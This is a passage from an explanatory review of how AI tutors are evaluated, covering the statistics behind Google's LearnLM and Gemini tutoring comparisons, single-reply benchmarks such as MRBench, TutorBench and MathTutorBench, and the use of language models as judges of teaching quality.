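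Another difficulty is that the answers are ordered but the distances between them are unknown. When Google averages the scores, it assumes that the step from "about the same" to "slightly better" is as large as the step from "better" to "much better". Suppose five reviewers compare Tutor A with Tutor B. Four find Tutor B slightly better, and one finds Tutor A much better. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 3) / 5 = +0.2, in favour of Tutor B. If "much better" is worth five units rather than three, the same answers average −0.2, in favour of Tutor A.

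Statisticians can avoid this assumption with an ordinal model, which estimates where the boundaries between the answers lie instead of fixing them at equal intervals. With thousands of ratings and a large gap between tutors, the two approaches usually rank the tutors in the same order. The choice matters more when the gap is small or when raters disagree sharply about one tutor, as they did about Tutor B here.

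### Averages, credible intervals and three kinds of percentage

*LearnLM* analyses its ratings with Bayesian hierarchical linear regressions. In the simplest form of such a model,

rating = the tutor's average + the reviewer's usual leniency or severity + everything else.

If one reviewer scores every tutor a point lower than her colleagues do, and happens to read many of GPT-4o's conversations but few of LearnLM's, a plain average will make GPT-4o look worse than it is. The hierarchical model estimates her severity from all her ratings and corrects for it. The correction is smaller for a reviewer with only two or three ratings, because the model attributes most of the apparent severity to chance.

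The model also accounts for repeated ratings by the same reviewer, because twenty ratings from one person carry less information than one rating each from twenty people. In May, 206 reviewers made 4,306 assessments, about 21 each. Without this adjustment, Google would have overstated the precision of its averages.

The error bars around Google's rubric scores are 95 percent credible intervals, meaning that each contains the true average with 95 percent probability if the model is right. A narrow interval is little evidence that the model's assumptions hold, such as equal steps between answers. A shift up or down also does not describe every difference between reviewers, because some use the whole scale and others stay close to the middle.

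Google then presents most of its results as percentages, and it uses three kinds that are easy to confuse.

The rubric scores are one kind. In the May report, Gemini's score for managing cognitive load is "82.1%, or +2.0 on the original scale", but the methods section contains no formula for the conversion. The obvious candidate is a straight line from 0 percent at −3 to 100 percent at +3:

percentage = 100 × (score + 3) / 6.

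This formula converts +2.0 to 83.3 percent, and 82.1 percent to +1.93, which rounds to +1.9. The formula is close but not exact, so Google may have rounded loosely or calculated the percentages in another way. On any such conversion, 82.1 percent is a rescaled average rating, not the share of reviewers who approved of Gemini or the share of items it satisfied. If every reviewer were neutral on every item, a tutor would get 50 percent, and if they all chose "agree" throughout, it would get 83 percent.

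*LearnLM* reports a second kind of percentage, the average strength of preference, where zero means no preference. Reviewers preferred LearnLM by 31 percent over GPT-4o, 13 percent over Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11 percent over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google probably calculated these figures by dividing the average score by the maximum of 3. If so, LearnLM's lead over GPT-4o was about 0.93 points, a little less than "slightly better". Its lead over Claude was about 0.33 points, a third of the way from "about the same" to "slightly better". The abstract calls these preferences substantial, which is too strong a word for the smaller ones.

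The third kind is the win rate, the share of assessments, excluding ties, in which reviewers preferred a given tutor. In May, Gemini's win rate against all its rivals combined was 73.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for an even contest.

### Turning win rates into a ranking

To rank the models in May, Google used the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for converting the results of paired contests into ratings. It gives each tutor a strength, written β, and assumes that the probability of tutor i beating tutor j is

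P = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

If we divide P by the probability of the opposite result and take the natural logarithm, the formula becomes

ln(P / (1 − P)) = βᵢ − βⱼ.

The left side is the log-odds of a win, so the model turns each win rate into a difference in strength. Reviewers who had a preference chose Gemini over Claude 3.7 Sonnet 71.3 percent of the time when asked "Which tutor demonstrated better tutoring?" The odds are 0.713 / 0.287 = 2.48, and their natural logarithm is 0.91. Multiplying by 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7, converts this to Elo points, the units of chess ratings, and gives Gemini a lead of about 158 points over Claude.

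The same calculation gives its lead over each of the other models.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro against | Win rate without ties | Log-odds | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 61.0% | 0.45 | 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 0.91 | 158 |
| OpenAI o3 | 74.2% | 1.06 | 183 |
| GPT-4o | 81.8% | 1.50 | 261 |

This matches Google's ranking, in which ChatGPT-4o came second, Claude and o3 tied for third, and GPT-4o came last.

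The Bradley–Terry model is most useful when many competitors have played one another, because it combines all the results into one consistent set of ratings. Google's arena seems to have been simpler, with Gemini in every match-up and its four rivals never compared with one another. Google reports 1,333 match-ups over 49 scenarios, with an average of 6.8 role-players for each pair of models in each scenario. Dividing 1,333 by 49 × 6.8 gives almost exactly 4 pairs, out of the ten that five models can form.

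If so, the ratings of the other four models rest entirely on how each did against Gemini. The rating model predicts that ChatGPT-4o would beat GPT-4o about 74 percent of the time, but no reviewer compared them. The prediction assumes that tutoring quality is a single strength that works the same way against every opponent. Reviewers might instead prefer a patient questioner to a friendly explainer, and the friendly explainer to a terse expert, yet be divided between the patient questioner and the terse expert. With only four pairs, all including Gemini, the rating model can fit any set of win rates perfectly, so the data can't show whether reviewers judge this way. The order of the other four models depends on this assumption, but Gemini's first place doesn't.

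Win rates also ignore how strongly reviewers felt, so a large Elo lead can reflect a small advantage that nearly everyone notices. If every reviewer found Gemini slightly better than a rival, its win rate would be 100 percent and its Elo lead would be infinite, although the average preference would be only +1. If 71.3 percent found it much better and the rest found it much worse, its Elo lead would be only 158, although the average preference would be higher, at about +1.3.

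Leaving out ties also makes the gap look larger. Suppose 40 out of 100 assessments favour Gemini, 16 favour Claude and 44 are ties. Without the ties, Gemini wins 40 out of 56, or 71.4 percent, and leads by about 159 Elo points. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, Gemini's win rate is 62 percent and its lead is 85 points. A published win rate that excludes ties is hard to interpret unless the number of ties is also reported.

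Google puts 95 percent confidence intervals around its Elo ratings by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the ratings on many random samples of the data and seeing how much they vary. The intervals are too narrow if this procedure treats the 4,306 assessments as independent. Three reviewers of the same match-up all see the same role-player on the same day, and if that role-player happened to get unusually good responses from Gemini, all three will tend to favour it. Resampling whole role-players or scenarios, with all the assessments for each kept together, would be safer.

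### Five nearly equal scores

In the May study, Gemini scored higher than the other four models on each of the five principles. Its scores hardly differed from one principle to another.

| Principle | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Score by the straight-line formula |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 84.4% | +2.06 |
| Curiosity | 82.9% | +1.97 |
| Metacognition | 82.8% | +1.97 |
| Cognitive load | 82.1% | +1.93 |
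| Adaptation to the learner | 82.0% | +1.92 |

The highest and lowest scores are 0.14 points apart on a scale that spans six points. Gemini may be about equally good at all five, but a halo effect would also produce scores this close.

The averages alone can't settle this. The made-up scores below show two reviews of the same tutor under each explanation.

| | Active learning | Cognitive load | Metacognition | Curiosity | Adaptation |
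|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Halo effect** | | | | | |
| First conversation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second conversation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Separate judgments** | | | | | |
| First conversation | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second conversation | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Every principle averages 2 in both cases. With a halo effect, the scores rise and fall together from one conversation to the next, while separate judgments produce scores that vary within a conversation. Detecting a halo effect therefore requires correlations between the scores in individual reviews. Scores could also correlate without a halo effect, because a tutor that is good at one thing in a conversation may well be good at others, and because several rubric items reward the same behaviour. The same problem arises with LLM judges.

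An experiment could separate the explanations more cleanly. Researchers could take a transcript in which the tutor gives away the answer and write a second version in which the tutor is warmer but gives away just as much. If reviewers scored the warmer tutor better on not giving answers away, that would be a halo effect.

The December results offer some evidence that reviewers tell the principles apart. LearnLM had the highest score in every category, but it stood out most on active learning, metacognition and curiosity. A pure halo effect should have raised all the categories by about the same amount. The evidence is modest because those three categories also have the most items about questions, feedback and encouragement, which are easy to notice in a transcript.

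Google also ran narrower tests, which it presents as support for the arena results, but Gemini's lead in them is less uniform. When Google asked the models to rewrite articles for a particular school grade, Gemini missed the target by 0.99 grades on average, and ChatGPT-4o, the next best, missed by 1.74. The two tied at 84.1 percent accuracy in marking 2,000 short answers by students in Ghana. Gemini scored 87.4 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 85.8 percent at recognising whether a student's mathematics was right or wrong. For this last test, Google had changed the grader from an OpenAI model to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was therefore grading its own answers as well as its rivals', so its 1.6-point lead means little.

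These tests cover only part of what the rubric items describe. A model that can rewrite a Wikipedia article for fourth graders may still not notice that a particular fourth grader is confused, and a model that finds an error must still help the student find it. But Gemini's advantage in the narrow tests ranged from large to none, while its five rubric scores were nearly equal, so it would be unwise to treat those scores as five separate findings.

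### When role-players and reviewers disagree

In May, the educators who role-played students told Google in which conversation they had been better able to achieve the learning goal, and they ranked Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equally. Google asked the educators who reviewed the same conversations which tutor had better helped the student achieve the goal, and they ranked Gemini first.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the match-ups were spread evenly, about 333 of them paired Gemini with ChatGPT-4o. With that many, chance would rarely move an even split more than five or six percentage points from 50 percent, or slightly more with ties excluded. A preference as strong as the 61 percent that reviewers gave Gemini for better tutoring would probably have shown up.

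In December, too, reviewers preferred LearnLM to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but role-players had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either model. Both groups preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o.

Google's explanation is that students often like help that isn't good for them. It cites a 2019 experiment by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues, in which university physics students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but added that it was no good as a tutor. On this reading, the role-players reported how pleasant and quick the session felt, while the reviewers could judge the teaching more soberly because they didn't have to do the work themselves.

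The December comments fit this account. Google's researchers read a sample of 203 explanations that role-players gave for their preferences. How much the tutor challenged the student came up in 33 percent of explanations from role-players who preferred LearnLM, against 16 percent from those who preferred another model. Those who preferred another model more often mentioned clarity, the amount of information or the style of conversation.

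The disagreement can also be a reason to doubt the reviewers' preferences. A role-player knows which explanations were confusing and when the tutor asked too many questions, while a reviewer has only the transcript. Reviewers also compared the tutors just after filling in the 25-item rubric twice. The rubric included items on whether each tutor gave away answers too quickly and whether it asked questions, so reviewers probably had these qualities in mind when they decided which tutor had helped the student more. If so, their preference partly repeats the rubric score and can't independently confirm it. Google could test this by having half the reviewers state their preference before they see the rubric.

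The two groups may also have understood the learning goal differently. A role-player told to act like a student who wants a quick fix for some Python code may reasonably feel that a tutor who supplies the fix has met the goal. A reviewer is more likely to think the goal is to learn Python.

Delays are a more mundane explanation. Google ran Gemini on experimental servers, and several role-players complained that it was slow. One reported waiting ten minutes for a response, and another preferred ChatGPT-4o because Gemini lagged. Reviewers reading a transcript would not have experienced these delays. Slow replies could therefore have reduced Gemini's votes among role-players without making its teaching any worse. Delays can't easily explain the December result too, unless LearnLM was also slow, so they are probably only part of the explanation.

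If Google is right, a developer should trust reviewers over users and accept some complaints. But if the reviewers were mostly applying the rubric, doing so would make the tutor more annoying for no proven benefit. We can't tell which is true from either group's ratings, because the role-players had little to learn and the reviewers saw no test results.

*LearnLM* also includes a small study with people closer to real learners. Eighteen medical students held 290 conversations with LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, based on medical scenarios. Their average ratings favoured LearnLM on all four questions, but the difference was statistically significant only for which tutor was more enjoyable. This is some evidence against the idea that students dislike a tutor with better pedagogy, but it doesn't show that the students learned more from LearnLM.

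### A comparison run by the winner

Google developed the winning model in both studies and also wrote the scenarios, the rubric and the instructions to the tutors. Hiding the models' identities kept the educators from favouring a brand, but it could not correct for any test choices that suited Google's model.

Google had trained its model for this kind of test. To build LearnLM, it collected conversations that began with teaching instructions, asked people to judge how well different replies followed those instructions, and trained the model towards the replies people preferred. It later added this work to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scenarios in both comparisons also begin with teaching instructions, many of which tell the tutor not to give answers away. Training a tutor to do what teachers ask is sensible, and the 13 percent preference for LearnLM over Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was built from,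 suggests that it worked. Competitors who had not trained their models for such instructions were at a disadvantage, which might shrink if someone else wrote the scenarios.

Another, smaller asymmetry was that Google limited Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before each reply, to keep conversations moving, while Gemini used its default setting. A higher limit might not have made Claude teach any better. But reviewers never saw how long a reply took, so they would have seen any benefit from extra reasoning without the longer wait.

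Outside evidence suggests that Gemini's lead was not just a product of Google's test. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first among 16 models on TutorBench, its tutoring benchmark. Gemini scored 55.7 percent, which Scale Labs interprets as failing nearly half of the essential criteria. The two scores are on different scales, but a reader who saw only the 82 percent from Google's rubric could easily have thought the best AI tutor of 2025 had little room to improve.

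## Labelling single tutor replies: MRBench and TutorBench

Reviewers using Google's rubric read whole conversations and rated them on a seven-point agreement scale. TutorBench instead judges a single reply with several pass-or-fail checks. MRBench, another benchmark, gives each reply eight labels, most of them "yes", "to some extent" or "no".

Judging tutors by single replies goes back to the AI Teacher Test, which Anaïs Tack and Chris Piech proposed in 2022 and tried on GPT-3 and Blender, an early chatbot. Raters saw part of a lesson with two possible replies and judged which one sounded more like a teacher, showed a better understanding of the student and helped the student more. These questions are broad, and later teams used their own criteria, such as care or usefulness, which made their results hard to compare.

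### Eight labels for one reply

In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) merged the competing criteria into eight dimensions and built MRBench around them. MRBench contains 192 conversations about school mathematics, each of which stops just after the student makes a mistake or shows confusion. Sixty come from Bridge, a collection of real tutoring sessions with elementary pupils. The other 132 come from MathDial, in which human tutors taught a language model that played the student. Seven language models each wrote the next tutor reply for every conversation. Expert tutors wrote another 192 replies and novices wrote 60, for a total of 1,596.

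In one example, a student answers that 5 × 6 is 50. The tutor says this is not quite right, points out that 5 × 10 is 50, and asks the student to try again. Maurya and colleagues label this reply "yes" for identifying the mistake. The other labels in the last column are one plausible reading of the reply.

| Dimension | What the rater decides | Desired label | Example reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Does the tutor recognise a mistake? | Yes | Yes |
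| Mistake location | Does the reply point to a genuine mistake and where it is? | Yes | Yes |
| Revealing of the answer | Does the tutor give the final answer, right or wrong? | No | No |
| Providing guidance | Does the tutor offer correct and relevant help? | Yes | Yes |
| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes | Yes |
| Coherence | Does the reply fit what the student said? | Yes | Yes |
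| Tutor tone | Is it encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging | Neutral |
| Human-likeness | Does the reply sound natural? | Yes | Yes |

The reply earns seven of the eight desired labels, but MRBench doesn't add them up. It calculates a desired annotation match rate (DAMR) for each tutor on each dimension:

DAMR = 100 × (number of the tutor's replies with the desired label) / (number of the tutor's replies).

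The example reply therefore raises its tutor's rate on seven dimensions and lowers it on tone. "To some extent" counts the same as "no", so a tutor that only roughly locates the mistake in every reply gets zero for mistake location.

| Tutor | Mistake location | Answer not revealed | Guidance | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 53.1% | 76.0% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 84.4% | 80.7% | 77.1% | 74.5% |
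| Human experts | 63.0% | 90.6% | 67.2% | 76.0% |
| Human novices | 16.7% | 80.0% | 11.7% | 1.7% |

GPT-4 and Llama locate mistakes equally well, but GPT-4 gives the answer away in nearly half of its replies, which often leaves the student with nothing to do. The novices do well at not revealing the answer, but largely because replies such as "this is a good try" contain no help, so the scores need to be read together.

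The main results probably overstate how often expert tutors used an encouraging tone. They give 92.19 percent of replies, but the breakdown gives 14.43 percent for Bridge and 11.17 percent for MathDial. The average weighted by number of conversations is 12.19 percent, so 92.19 looks like a misprint for 12.19. If so, the experts were usually neutral and rarely encouraging, even though "encouraging" is the desired label for tone.

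With that correction, Llama beats the experts on six of the eight dimensions. But in a small test of *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025), a tool that automates four of the labels, annotators who saw replies side by side chose the expert's reply in 60 percent of the comparisons that included one. The annotators picked which conversations and tutors to compare, so the test doesn't directly compare Llama with the experts, but it suggests that desired labels may miss some of what people value in a reply.

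### Agreement on the labels, by people and by machines

MRBench's four annotators had postgraduate degrees in computer science but were not required to have teaching experience, so their labels don't show that teachers approve of a tutor. Maurya and colleagues argue that the annotators could judge replies as potential users. On 40 conversations that two annotators labelled independently, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.71, but the paper gives no separate figures for the eight dimensions.

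In *EduFair-Bench* (2026), which uses a similar set of labels, three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 1.00 on whether the tutor recognised a mistake and on tone, 0.93 on whether the tutor leaked the answer, and 0.81 on both scaffolding and actionability. They had refined the definitions in four workshops on 180 replies. These figures apparently come from the same replies, so agreement on new ones would probably be lower. In *SocraticRepair* (2026), a computer science student and an LLM judge labelled 40 replies, with a kappa of 0.83 for premature disclosure and 0.66 for adaptive feedback. In both studies, raters agreed more on whether the answer appeared than on whether the help suited the student.

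Maurya and colleagues also used two language models to apply their labels. Most of the correlations with the human labels were negative, some as low as −0.8. Random labels would give correlations of about zero, so values this low probably reflect a systematic fault, such as a misread scale.

A larger attempt at automation followed in 2025, as a competition at BEA, a workshop on language technology for education (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*). More than 50 teams took part. They received 2,476 labelled replies and had to predict the labels of another 1,547 on four dimensions.

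The organisers ranked the systems by macro F1. For a single label, F1 combines precision P, the share of a system's uses of the label that are right, with recall R, the share of cases deserving the label that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. In the test data, 73.6 percent of replies were labelled "yes" for mistake identification. A program that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.85 on that label and zero on the other two, so its macro F1 is 0.28.

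| Dimension | Accuracy of always choosing the commonest label | Best accuracy | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 73.6% | 88.0% | 0.72 |
| Mistake location | 58.1% | 76.8% | 0.60 |
| Providing guidance | 53.1% | 70.5% | 0.58 |
| Actionability | 49.2% | 75.6% | 0.71 |

Guidance was the hardest dimension, probably because a rater must judge whether the help is correct and relevant. When the organisers merged "to some extent" with "yes", the best F1 scores rose to between 0.79 and 0.92. In *GRADE*, Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026) later trained a model that scored 0.77 for mistake identification, better than the competition systems they compared it with. On the other three dimensions, their models did no better than those systems, whose best scores were 0.67 to 0.69. All these figures come from the development data, so they aren't strictly comparable with those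 in the table.

Error rates also varied by tutor. Predictions disagreed with the human labels on 18 percent of replies by Phi-3, a small and often incoherent model, but on 37 percent of those by human experts. An automatic labeller with respectable overall accuracy could therefore still rank tutors wrongly. In a separate track, the best system identified which tutor had written a reply with an F1 of 0.97. A labeller could similarly learn to recognise Phi-3's style and rate its replies as bad, but it would then be of little use on a tutor absent from its training data.

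The conversation that most teams got wrong also gives reason to doubt the human labels. In the problem, a family of seven shares 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and each person gets the same number of each dessert. The student correctly works out 6, 9 and 3, then rejects these numbers because they differ from one another. GPT-4 confirmed the numbers and explained how the student had misread the question, but the annotators gave its reply "no" on all four dimensions. Mistral's reply said there was a misunderstanding without confirming the numbers, and got a "yes" for identifying the mistake. Kochmar and colleagues attribute the difficulty to an ambiguous problem. The labels also fit this conversation badly because the student's mistake was to doubt a correct answer.

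### A new rubric for every case

MRBench's raters answer the same eight questions about every reply, whereas experts write separate criteria for each case in TutorBench, which Scale AI released in 2025. Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, in *TutorBench*, describe 1,490 cases in six high-school science and mathematics subjects. Depending on the case, the tutor must adapt an explanation to a follow-up question, assess a wrong solution, or give a hint to a student who is stuck partway. The expert writes an ideal reply and turns it into 3 to 39 criteria, and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, marks the tutor's reply pass or fail on each one. On a sample of cases, the judge agreed with human experts 78 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 75 percent of the time.

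Critical criteria carry a weight of 5, minor ones a weight of 1, and serious faults a weight of −5. The score for a case is

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria marked as present) / (sum of the positive weights).

In one case, a student is calculating the mean and standard deviation of classmates' study hours and needs a hint. Three of the criteria are +5 for explaining that the square root of the variance gives the standard deviation in the original units, +1 for clear formatting, and −5 for revealing the final answer. On these three alone, a well-formatted reply that explains the square root but reveals the answer scores (5 + 1 − 5) / 6 = 0.17. A well-formatted reply that withholds the answer and leaves the square root for later gets the same score.

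The second reply may be the better one. The model's reply printed with this case asks the student to check the mean first, which is sensible because the standard deviation depends on it. But the criteria describe a complete reply, so a tutor that takes one step at a time loses points for the steps it leaves for later. Srinivasa and colleagues found that OpenAI's study mode, a version of ChatGPT designed with teachers, scored 46.9 percent, against 55.3 percent for GPT-5 without study mode. Study mode scored lower partly because it often stopped halfway to ask the student a question. They acknowledge that TutorBench is not suited to judging such partial replies, although study mode also met fewer criteria when it answered in full.

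*TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how tutors respond to students with challenging behaviour. Its criteria for each category of student are alternative approaches, and a reply passes if it meets any one of them. According to the paper, requiring several could favour broad, abstract replies over those that apply one approach clearly. However, a reply that meets one criterion can pass even if it is poor in other respects.

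Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on TutorBench in 2025, 55.7 percent. This was low partly because Srinivasa and colleagues kept only cases on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50 percent. On the latest leaderboard from Scale Labs, Meta's Muse Spark leads with 68.6 percent, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro is third, ahead of the newer Claude Opus 4.6 (53.7) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (53.0). The newest entries date from spring 2026, so the leaderboard doesn't cover the strongest current models.

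Muse Spark's lead is much larger than any other gap near the top. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) covers the model's launch. Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, came from Scale AI, which runs the benchmark. This connection isn't evidence of anything improper, but it makes an independent repeat of the test more valuable. The other scores are puzzling too, because models that improved greatly at most tasks barely changed on this one. Either they didn't become better tutors, or their replies still omit points that the experts' lists require.

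### Solving a problem and teaching it

A model that solves more problems is not necessarily a better tutor. In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) tested models on seven tasks, including solving word problems, finding a student's first wrong step and writing the tutor's next reply. To score the replies, they trained a small language model to rate questions and hints above explanations that give away the solution. The scaffolding score is the share of cases in which this scorer rates the tested model's reply above a human teacher's. The scorer ranked expert teachers' replies above novices' in 84 percent of 482 test pairs.

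| Model | Problems solved | Scaffolding score, short prompt | Scaffolding score, detailed teaching prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Qwen2.5-Math, a model built for mathematical reasoning, solves 88 percent of the problems but almost never writes a reply that the scorer rates above the teacher's. Llama-3.2-3B solves far fewer but matches LearnLM at scaffolding.

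Problem solving and scaffolding look unrelated across all eight models in Macina and colleagues' results, with a correlation of about −0.06, although they call the relationship a trade-off. Better evidence of a trade-off comes from a model that other researchers trained from Qwen2.5-Math to tutor by asking questions. It scored 0.39 on scaffolding, compared with 0.06 for Qwen2.5-Math, but it solved 73 percent of problems instead of 88 and was much worse at telling whether a student's solution was correct.

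Part of the gap arises because the training data marked replies as worse if they contained part of the solution, so a model that habitually solves problems must score badly. A low score can also reflect a model's default behaviour more than its ability. GPT-4o scaffolded much better, rising from 0.50 to 0.82, when the prompt told it to nudge the student and ask guiding questions.

### What a single reply leaves out

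Single replies allow a direct comparison of tutors, because every tutor answers the same student. In Google's studies, the conversations could diverge, and relatively few provided usable ratings of how tutors handled mistakes, whereas all 192 conversations in MRBench end in a mistake or confusion. Raters can also check a definite question about one message quickly, and developers can rerun an automated benchmark after every change to a tutor. The labels are also easy to reuse. *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, for example, applied MRBench's dimensions to feedback for real programming students.

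Labels for single replies can't capture how help should change over a session. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) describes a programming tutor that gives more or less help depending on what the learner does. Such a tutor might demonstrate a step in the first problem, give a hint in the second, and tell the student to go ahead in the third. This may be excellent teaching, but under MRBench's definitions the last reply provides no guidance. MRBench avoids this problem by including only students who need help, so it can't test whether a tutor stops helping at the right time.

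Pacing is also hard to judge from a short excerpt. MRBench's conversations average about five turns, and none in MathTutorBench has more than ten. Even within that range, Llama-3.1-70B's scaffolding score fell from 0.63 to 0.49 on the longer conversations, while LearnLM's stayed about the same. Macina and colleagues suggest that simple questioning stops working as a conversation goes on. Scores for single replies can't show whether a tutor would change its approach when this happens. Maurya and colleagues say that their ratings should eventually extend to whole conversations.

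### When giving the answer is good teaching

In MRBench, the desired label for revealing the answer is always "no". Maurya and colleagues justify this on the grounds that most conversations are short and the mistakes come early in the student's solution. The experts in their data revealed the answer in only about 9 percent of replies.

Other evaluations apply the rule more generally. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), which examines the mismatch between benchmarks and real use, includes a five-point scale that combines the standards of four benchmarks. A reply gets the top mark if it withholds the answer completely, targets the student's error and leaves the thinking to the student. A reply that explains the full solution gets a 1.

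This is a poor standard for a student who doesn't know the method. Beginners often learn more from studying a worked example than from attempting a similar problem, because searching for a method uses up the working memory they need to understand it. The advantage shrinks, and can reverse, as they become more skilled. MRBench's wording partly allows for this, because a tutor can work through a similar problem without revealing the answer to the original one. The same reply would probably score badly on the five-point scale because it explains instead of asking.

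In very simple problems, a hint may come close to giving the answer. GPT-4 revealed the answer in 74 percent of the Bridge conversations, which are often about one-step arithmetic, and in 34 percent of those from MathDial. If a student has guessed 5 × 6 wrongly three times, a tutor might reasonably say that it is 30, show why, and ask for 6 × 6. A rater who sees only that reply will mark it down for revealing the answer and will not see whether the student solved the next problem.

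In TutorBench, the rule about giving away the answer depends on the assigned task. The criteria can penalise a tutor for doing so when the task is to provide a hint, but they reward explaining when the task is to explain. The same criteria apply even if a student who asked for a hint turns out to need more.

Teachers can disagree about how much to tell a student. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) gives an example in which three annotators preferred a question that let the student find an inconsistency, and a fourth preferred a reply that pointed out how much travel time remained. A majority label would omit the fourth annotator's view, although the direct reply might suit a student who had already missed the point twice.

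*TutorMoments* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, examines what each moment in a tutoring session requires. Twenty-seven mathematics teachers annotated transcripts of real tutoring and marked 738 moments when the tutor should make the problem more accessible and 260 when the tutor should push the student to think harder. Language models then took over at such moments, with another model playing the student. When prompted only to tutor well, they tended to help too much. A rule against giving answers away therefore corrects a common fault in AI tutors. But about three quarters of the marked moments called for more support. That support could be a hint rather than an answer, but a tutor that always holds back would fail many of these students.

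Raters of single replies could make the same allowance, as Google's experts did in 2024. MRBench's raters could decide whether the student needed to see the answer before they judged the tutor for giving it. They would probably agree with each other less often, since checking whether a reply contains the number 30 is much easier than deciding whether the student needed to see it.

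## Language models as raters of teaching

Few developers can pay teachers to reread hundreds of conversations after every change to a tutor, so many use an LLM judge instead. TutorBench uses an LLM judge for all of its scores. The first attempts to automate MRBench's labels worked poorly, but newer judges often agree with human raters about as well as human raters agree with one another.

### How a judge applies a rubric

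The judge is usually a general-purpose model with a long prompt. The prompt contains the tutor's reply or the whole conversation, a definition of each dimension, a description of what the scores mean, and a fixed answer format that a program can read.

The *EduFair-Bench* prompt has the judge first decide whether the student's last message contained a mistake. The judge scores whether the tutor addressed the mistake only if there was one, so a tutor can't lose points for ignoring a nonexistent mistake. The prompt is much stricter about giving away answers. The judge must mark a leak when in doubt, and leaks include intermediate values, the name of the key concept and any hint that leaves only one possible next thought.

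By that standard, Tutor B's reply to the sign error is probably a leak, because a student who knows that 17 is the right size has little left to work out except the sign. The same reply earned a 7 in the first illustration for not giving away answers too quickly. Both raters could be applying their rubrics correctly.

On longer scales, the prompt describes in words what particular scores look like. These descriptions are called anchors. *REAT* (2026), which presents a tutoring system with a built-in critic, has these anchors for scaffolding:

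| Score | What the tutor does |
|---|---|
| 4 | Guides the student step by step to make the key inference independently |
| 2 | Asks questions and answers them itself, or narrows the reasoning heavily |
| 1 | Guides so much that the student has little thinking left to do |
| 0 | Gives the answer or the full solution |

Tutor A gets a 0. Tutor B could get a 4 or a 2, depending on whether the judge treats a question about signs as narrowing the reasoning too much. This system uses the scores to send weak replies back for revision before it learns from them.

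Detailed anchors are meant to stop judges from rewarding length or familiar keywords. *PersonalPlan* (2026), which covers personalised programming lessons, describes scores of 5, 3 and 1 and leaves the judge to interpolate the others. *Geist in the Machine* does the same, citing research which found that describing the intermediate scores has little effect on LLM judges.

The judge's scores also depend on what it can read. In the experiments in *Geist in the Machine*, judges that saw a tutor's reply without the conversation treated careful work with a confused learner as failure, and adding the conversation solved the problem. An early version also showed judges the private drafts and criticism that some tutors produced before replying. This could raise those tutors' scores for reasoning that no learner would see, so later judges saw only the messages between tutor and learner.

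A judge can score the whole rubric in one request or each item in a separate request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests for its main results, to limit halo effects. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested this on student essays, measuring halo as the correlation that remains between a judge's scores after a statistical model has accounted for the quality of the essay. With a separate request for each of five writing skills, the median halo across six cheaper judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate requests cost more, since Google's 25 items would need 25 requests for every conversation.

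### Agreement with human raters

*MisconceptDialogue* (2026) compares four LLM judges with three human annotators on 200 mathematics tutoring dialogues, half clean and half of borderline quality. The annotators agreed moderately with one another, with an average kappa of 0.51 on the clean dialogues and 0.55 on the borderline ones. The judges agreed more closely with the annotators' majority vote, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.91 on the clean dialogues and 0.74 to 0.87 on the borderline ones.

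The judges were compared with the majority vote of three annotators, which is an easier target than a single annotator because it cancels some individual errors. If each annotator is right 86 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and half the dialogues deserve each label, then two annotators have a kappa of 0.52 with each other, close to the figure in the study. The majority of three is right 95 percent of the time. A judge as good as one annotator has a kappa of about 0.64 with the majority, and a perfect judge has about 0.89. On these rough assumptions, the four judges still did better than a single annotator, but by a smaller margin than the raw figures imply.

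The kappas for the clean dialogues also depend on a small number of cases. GPT-5-mini matched the majority on 97 of 100 dialogues, with a kappa of 0.853. Those figures imply that about 88 of the dialogues had the same label, so only about a dozen tested whether the judge could recognise the rarer one.

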